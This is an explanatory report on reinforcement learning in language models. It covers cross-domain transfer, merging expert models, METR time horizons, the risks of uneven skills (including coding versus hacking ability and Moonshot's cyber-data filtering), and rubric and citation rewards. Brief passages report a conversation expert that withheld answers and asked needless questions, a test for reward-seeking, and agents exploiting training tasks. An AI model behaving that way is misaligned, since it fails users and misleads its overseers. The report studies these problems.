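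Reflection's main evidence of improvement without direct practice is Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. The score rose from 50.1% at the 27% mark to 57.9% at the 83% mark, and the reinforcement learning included no search or browsing tasks before the 83% mark. Reflection had changed the search system behind the test, so the measurements start at 27%, after the change, and the new system doesn't explain the rise.

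However, the model already had some ability to search. Before reinforcement learning, Reflection fine-tuned it on examples from all its training domains, which presumably included search. Later practice may have helped it use that ability, for example by teaching it to keep track of a long task. Beam is also more than 100 times the size of the models in the controlled studies, but so much else differs that we can't tell from its results how much its size contributed.

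Because there was only one run and no control, we can't tell which tasks caused the improvement. Between the two measurements the model trained on mathematics, science, contest programming and software engineering, and the training mixture changed again after the software phase. Any of these could have helped, or more reinforcement learning of almost any kind could have. The run also can't show how much faster BrowseComp would have risen with search tasks in the mix, which a developer needs to know before deciding whether to pay for them. Reflection added search tasks for the last part of the run, so it evidently didn't think transfer made them unnecessary.

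A controlled experiment would train separate copies of the 27% checkpoint with equal compute, one on mathematics and science, another on software, and another on search. Beam's mathematics and science phase alone took about a quarter of the four-week run, so repeating it once would occupy the same hardware for roughly a week. This helps explain why controlled studies usually use small models.

### Training separate experts and merging them

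Developers can limit interference by training a separate copy of the model for each domain and combining the copies afterwards. For its largest model, the K2-Horizon team trained five such experts from the same checkpoint, one each for search, office work, tool use, reasoning, and instruction following. The instruction-following expert's training also covered admitting when it didn't know an answer. Each expert could have its own settings, such as 128 attempts per task for tool use and eight for instruction following.

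The team then merged the experts' weights, which took a few minutes. It averaged each weight only over the experts that had changed it, so a change made by one expert was kept in full. A plain average over five experts would keep only a fifth of such a change. For the parts of the network that process every token, where all the experts make overlapping changes, the team used a more elaborate method that avoids counting a shared change several times.

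| Benchmark | Before | Relevant expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| GDPval (office work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 37.8 | no expert | 46.1 |

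The merged model kept most of the experts' gains, though it lost about a third of the customer-service expert's gain. At web research, it beat the search expert by 5.6 points. Skills from the other experts may have helped there, but combining several sets of weights can also improve a model by cancelling out quirks that each expert picked up in training.

No expert was dedicated to terminal tasks, but two had related training, which makes the Terminal-Bench result less surprising. The office-work expert had practised running code and typing commands to produce its documents, and the reasoning expert had trained on coding problems. Without separate Terminal-Bench scores for the five experts, we can't tell whether one of them already had the skill or it emerged from the merger.

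Reflection combined two experts differently, one specialised in reasoning and long tasks and the other in conversation and safety. A third copy, the student, attempted tasks from both areas. For each attempt, one expert acted as teacher and supplied its own probabilities for every possible next token, and training moved the student's probabilities towards those. The reasoning expert taught all mathematics, code and search tasks, the other expert taught safety and conversation, and each taught half of the attempts at instruction-following tasks.

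This worked well on most tests. On questions about long documents, the student scored 78.7%, compared with 66.3% for the reasoning expert and 78.0% for the conversation expert. It also scored higher than the reasoning expert on one software benchmark, 67.1% to 62.2%, but lower on DeepSWE, 40.2% to 43.4%. The method takes more compute than merging weights, because the student generates new attempts and the teachers process them.

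Even with separate experts, tasks within one expert's training can still interfere with each other. Reflection trained its conversation expert on customer-service tasks that required asking the user for missing details. The expert then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection reduced this by adding two graders that penalised the expert for asking needless questions and withholding answers.

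Neither developer published a comparison with a single model trained on all the domains together using the same compute, so the results don't show that separate experts work better than one model trained on a good mixture. Merging can leave a model with habits that depend on the kind of prompt. Reflection checked for this by placing hard reasoning problems inside casual conversations. The models still reasoned well, but they sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format.

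## What are the risks when skills grow unevenly?

Models have improved fastest at work that a program can check, which raises four worries. People may trust models too much on work that nobody can check quickly. AI may speed up work on stronger models more than research on keeping them safe. Models that get better at coding may also get better at hacking. Scientists may shift towards questions whose answers are easy to score. The evidence is strongest for the hacking risk and mostly indirect for the other three.

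### How wide the gaps are

The usual yardstick is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks for new models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people and then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate comes from a curve:

odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h ÷ t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly longer tasks become harder. With β = 0.6, roughly the average for METR's own tasks, each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

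METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to existing benchmarks in several fields.

| Domain | 50% horizon in early to mid-2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

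With a 50-fold gap, a model that could do half of software tasks lasting 100 minutes could do half of screen tasks lasting only two minutes. The length of task that models could do half the time was doubling at similar rates in both areas, so screen work was about two years behind but still improving. The cause may have been inaccurate mouse clicks, which were blamed for 75% of the failures on one of the two screen benchmarks. However, models did just as badly on the other benchmark when they could read the page as text.

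These levels are long out of date, and the comparison is biased because benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score. That also makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning, so METR expects real work to be harder than the benchmarks in every field. Work that is very hard to score is missing, so the true range of ability is probably wider than the table suggests. The method also fails where length doesn't predict difficulty. Models answer questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so a time horizon for video would mean little.

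Individual horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. These problems could explain a two-fold gap between domains, but not a fifty-fold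 one.

An average can also hide unevenness within a domain. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, it always solved a third, always failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the tasks with mixed results would give GRPO anything to learn from. OpenAI's internal figures show a similar spread. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. A program can test much of this code, so ease of checking can't fully explain where models are weak.

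The most direct evidence on judgement comes from METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the update's tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Two tests are a small sample, and the first would be more informative if we knew how many human designs the same staff would have called useful.

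### Trusting a model beyond its scores

METR's results suggest that it is unsafe to infer a model's general ability from its strength in one area, at least for designing evaluations. People tend to make this inference about each other, assuming that someone who solves very hard mathematics problems is clever in general. Making it about a model could lead a manager to accept the model's choice of research direction because it writes excellent code.

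People seem to read too much into the scores. MIT Technology Review noted that readers often misinterpreted METR's original chart, and METR now explains that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI can automate all jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Even in software, performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

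In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates how far off an extrapolation can be. At an 80% success rate, horizons projected from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure the projected horizons, so the gap is evidence against extending the chart more than against the chart itself. The internal tasks are also messier, which is Naam's point, but this makes the ratios hard to interpret.

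Users can correct a mistaken impression of a model by working with it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents all day, yet people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. This is reassuring about experienced users, but experience corrects people fastest when errors show up quickly. A broken program fails within minutes, while a poor research direction may take months to show its flaws and bad policy advice may take years. Users will therefore be slowest to find a model's limits in the areas where benchmarks are also least informative.

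None of this measures trust itself. A better study would show people a model's coding scores, ask them to predict how well it will do on judgement tasks, and compare their predictions with its results.

### Capability research pulling ahead of safety research

Much of the work of building stronger models can be scored quickly. A researcher changes the training code, runs it, and sees whether the model predicts text better or scores higher on tests. Safety work is often harder to score, because researchers want to know how a model would behave in a situation that hasn't arisen yet. Questions in ethics and policy may have no agreed answer. If AI mainly speeds up work that can be scored quickly, capability research will gain the most.

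A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Suppose agents do their share of research ten times faster. If they can do 80% of capability research and 50% of safety research, capability research speeds up 3.6 times and safety research 1.8 times. These shares are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but there is no matching figure for safety work. METR's two judgement tests fit the argument, since designing evaluations is a large part of safety research and weighing philosophical arguments is a large part of ethics.

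OpenAI answers that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and could help solve alignment and build defences. This is plausible for the many safety experiments that are ordinary programming with a countable result, like the test for reward-seeking that counted broken promises, and agents already search training tasks for exploits. The answer is less convincing for policy, because a law can take years to pass even if an agent drafts it quickly. If a law takes two years to pass and AI progress doubles in speed, lawmakers have to anticipate what would once have been four years of change.

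OpenAI also expects bottlenecks to keep the overall pace of research below what its counts of code and experiments suggest. In the formula, the slow part soon limits the total speedup. With s at 80%, infinitely fast agents would make capability research only five times faster. So the size of the gap depends mainly on how much of each field still needs human judgement and how much agent time companies give to safety.

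### Coding skill and hacking skill

To break into a program, an attacker has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it fails, and test the guess. Programmers fix bugs the same way, so hacking is close to a skill that AI developers train heavily. Hacking would also suit reinforcement learning, because it is easy to check whether an exploit gets control of the program.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Its progress was uneven even within hacking. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them.

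The Chinese company Moonshot has done something closer to an experiment. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning environments while trying to preserve general coding skill, according to a Reuters report relayed in InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

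| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. The most likely explanation is that most of the hacking gain came from general skill at coding and long tasks, although a filter can also miss relevant material.

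Moonshot said it only wanted to keep its open weights from pushing the absolute limit of hacking ability. By its own numbers it succeeded, since 81% is below the DeepSeek model's score and 90.5% would have been above it. It is harder to judge how much this weakened ordinary programming. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, but measuring any loss would also require the unfiltered version's score.

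Coding and hacking skills don't always rise together, and the earlier Kimi K3 is the best example. The Decoder reported that it came close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them at hacking. In British and American government tests, NIST gave it 32% on ExploitBench, which scores progress towards a working exploit. On 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choosing, according to TechInformed, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. The American models were tested with their safeguards off, so the comparison measured their ability rather than what an ordinary user could get them to do.

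So a model that scores well on coding isn't necessarily good at hacking, though that gap may not last. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months after announcing K3, and its score on the company's test more than doubled despite the removal. That test differs from ExploitBench, so we can't tell from it whether the new model would now succeed against Chrome's engine.

Filtering also gives weaker protection for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the missing skill back in, and the developer can't recall the weights after release. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders by letting more organisations check their own software. Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on how quickly defenders can fix the security flaws a model finds.

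### Science drawn towards easy scores

Suppose two research questions each take six months. AI then cuts the time for the first to one month, because a program can check the answers, but doesn't speed up the second. A scientist who wants the most value per month should now choose the second question only if it is worth at least six times as much as the first. If many scientists in a field chose this way, effort could move away from questions that need long fieldwork, new concepts or slow experiments.

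There is little direct evidence for such a drift. Training pools already lean this way. Reflection's pool excluded proofs and written explanations, and the K2 team's research tasks had to run within ten minutes. But this doesn't show that a scientific field will drift the same way, and a model may be useful on questions unlike those it trained on.

Scientists have always favoured problems they could solve, often with good results. If models answer checkable questions quickly, scientists could have more time for the rest. Some work that looks uncheckable may also only lack a good tool. The proof checker Lean, for example, lets a computer check arguments that once needed expert referees. A shift towards checkable questions would do real damage if universities and funders rewarded the number of results, because researchers would then choose questions that are easy to answer even when everyone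 agreed that others mattered more.

### Is uneven ability a problem in itself?

One objection to all four arguments is that skills spread. The experiments in the previous section found that training in one domain often helps in others, and METR's comparison found that skills in screen work were improving about as fast as software skills. If weak areas are only a few years behind, the risks are temporary. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) takes a middle position. It expects easily verified skills to run ahead of real-world usefulness, but expects usefulness to become high as well. Even a temporary gap can matter, particularly for safety research, which has to be ready before the models it concerns arrive.

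Every tool and every person has uneven skills, which is another objection to treating unevenness in models as a special risk. But a calculator's limits are obvious because it can't even attempt to write a letter, whereas a chatbot answers a question about research strategy as fluently as one about algebra, so its users get no warning when they leave its area of strength. People are a closer comparison, and institutions handle their unevenness with methods such as qualifications and references, but models change too often for such slow methods to keep up.

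Checking results can protect against mistakes, but it doesn't prevent misuse. Some also argue that checkable domains are the safest to automate first because someone can catch the errors, and a false proof does fail in Lean without harming anyone. But a successful hacking exploit is also easy to verify, and it is dangerous because it works.

### Rewards from written criteria

Developers are trying to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no exact check. One method is to write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for each request. A judge model scores the response on every criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum. Suppose the task is to write a leaflet for patients, with weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for plain language and 0.2 for covering the side effects. Scores of 90, 60 and 100 give a reward of 45 + 18 + 20 = 83.

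Difficulty matters here as much as in mathematics, and requests that are too easy can do more harm than overly easy mathematics problems. The judge may give equally good leaflets slightly different scores by chance, and GRPO magnifies these differences, whereas identical scores would leave the model unchanged.

Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, make requests harder as the model improves:

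1. At the start of each pass through the data, the model answers each request twice.
2. A tutor model compares the two answers. If they differ in quality or have real weaknesses, the request stays as it is.
3. If they are equally good, the tutor adds one new requirement to the request, and criteria for it to the rubric.
4. The model trains with GRPO on the updated requests, and the tutor checks them again on the next pass.

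The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 4,000 real user requests, with an 8-billion-parameter model as both tutor and judge. The table gives the average of five scores from three benchmarks, which test whether responses meet stated requirements.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| Fixed requests and rubrics | 50.5 |
| Requests made harder in advance (Evol-Instruct) | 50.2 |
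| Fixed requests, rubrics adapted to the model | 51.0 |
| Requests rewritten to suit the model (EVA) | 51.0 |
| LLM-as-a-Tutor | 52.0 |

Making requests harder without looking at the model's answers didn't help, which supports measuring difficulty on the model being trained. The tutor also did worse when it added requirements at random or to every request. But the scores in the table differ by less than three points, and the reported margins of error come from retesting each trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs.

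The tutor can only make requests harder, so it can't help with requests that are already too hard for the model. The benchmarks also measure how well a model follows explicit requirements. A judge can tell whether a leaflet mentions side effects far more easily than whether a research plan is wise, so these gains are no evidence that rubrics can teach the kind of judgement METR tested.

### Citations as a reward for scientific judgement

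Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, worked on that harder problem, using citations as the score. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching the papers in each pair by field and date. One paper in each pair had significantly more citations than the other. A model read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and received a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper.

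| Model | Test pairs, before → after | Papers from 2025, before → after | Conference review scores, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 5.3% → 61.9% | 23.3% → 66.3% | 1.6% → 73.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 58.1% → 77.3% | 64.7% → 80.9% | 65.3% → 79.4% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 69.7% → 82.7% | 71.7% → 83.1% | 76.8% → 88.5% |

The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and always choosing the first paper scores zero. The smallest model started below 25%, so much of its large gain must come from learning to answer consistently. Some of the larger models' gains may too. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the test pairs without this training, about the same as the best of the trained models.

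Still, the judges' gains extended to papers published after the training period and to predicting which of two papers reviewers had scored higher. The two Qwen3 models also gained 8 to 12 points on pairs matched for author and institution or for topic, so famous names can't explain the whole effect. However, the pairs had clear winners, and a scientist choosing between two promising projects has a harder choice.

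Tong and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter judge to train models that propose research ideas. For each starting paper, the model writes a group of ideas, and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A group of eight ideas takes 28 comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven gets a reward of 5/7. The average reward in a group is always one half, and the ideas almost never all get the same score. However, the reward only measures how an idea compares with the others in its group, so eight dull ideas produce as strong an update as eight brilliant ones.

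The trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas beat those of its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons judged by three other language models. Training with an ordinary model as the judge raised that figure to 73.0%, so the citation data accounts for only about a quarter of the gain over 50%. Against three strong models, the trained model won 54.2% of comparisons on average.

These results measure which ideas other language models expect to have impact. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas, and that some important papers attract few citations at first. A proposal model trained on citations could add to the drift towards easy scores by favouring ideas that resemble what a field already cites. The experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests a partial safeguard. Their predictor of experimental results stayed useful only because they kept running some of the proposals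 and feeding it the outcomes. For scientific ideas in general, getting each outcome could take a research team months.
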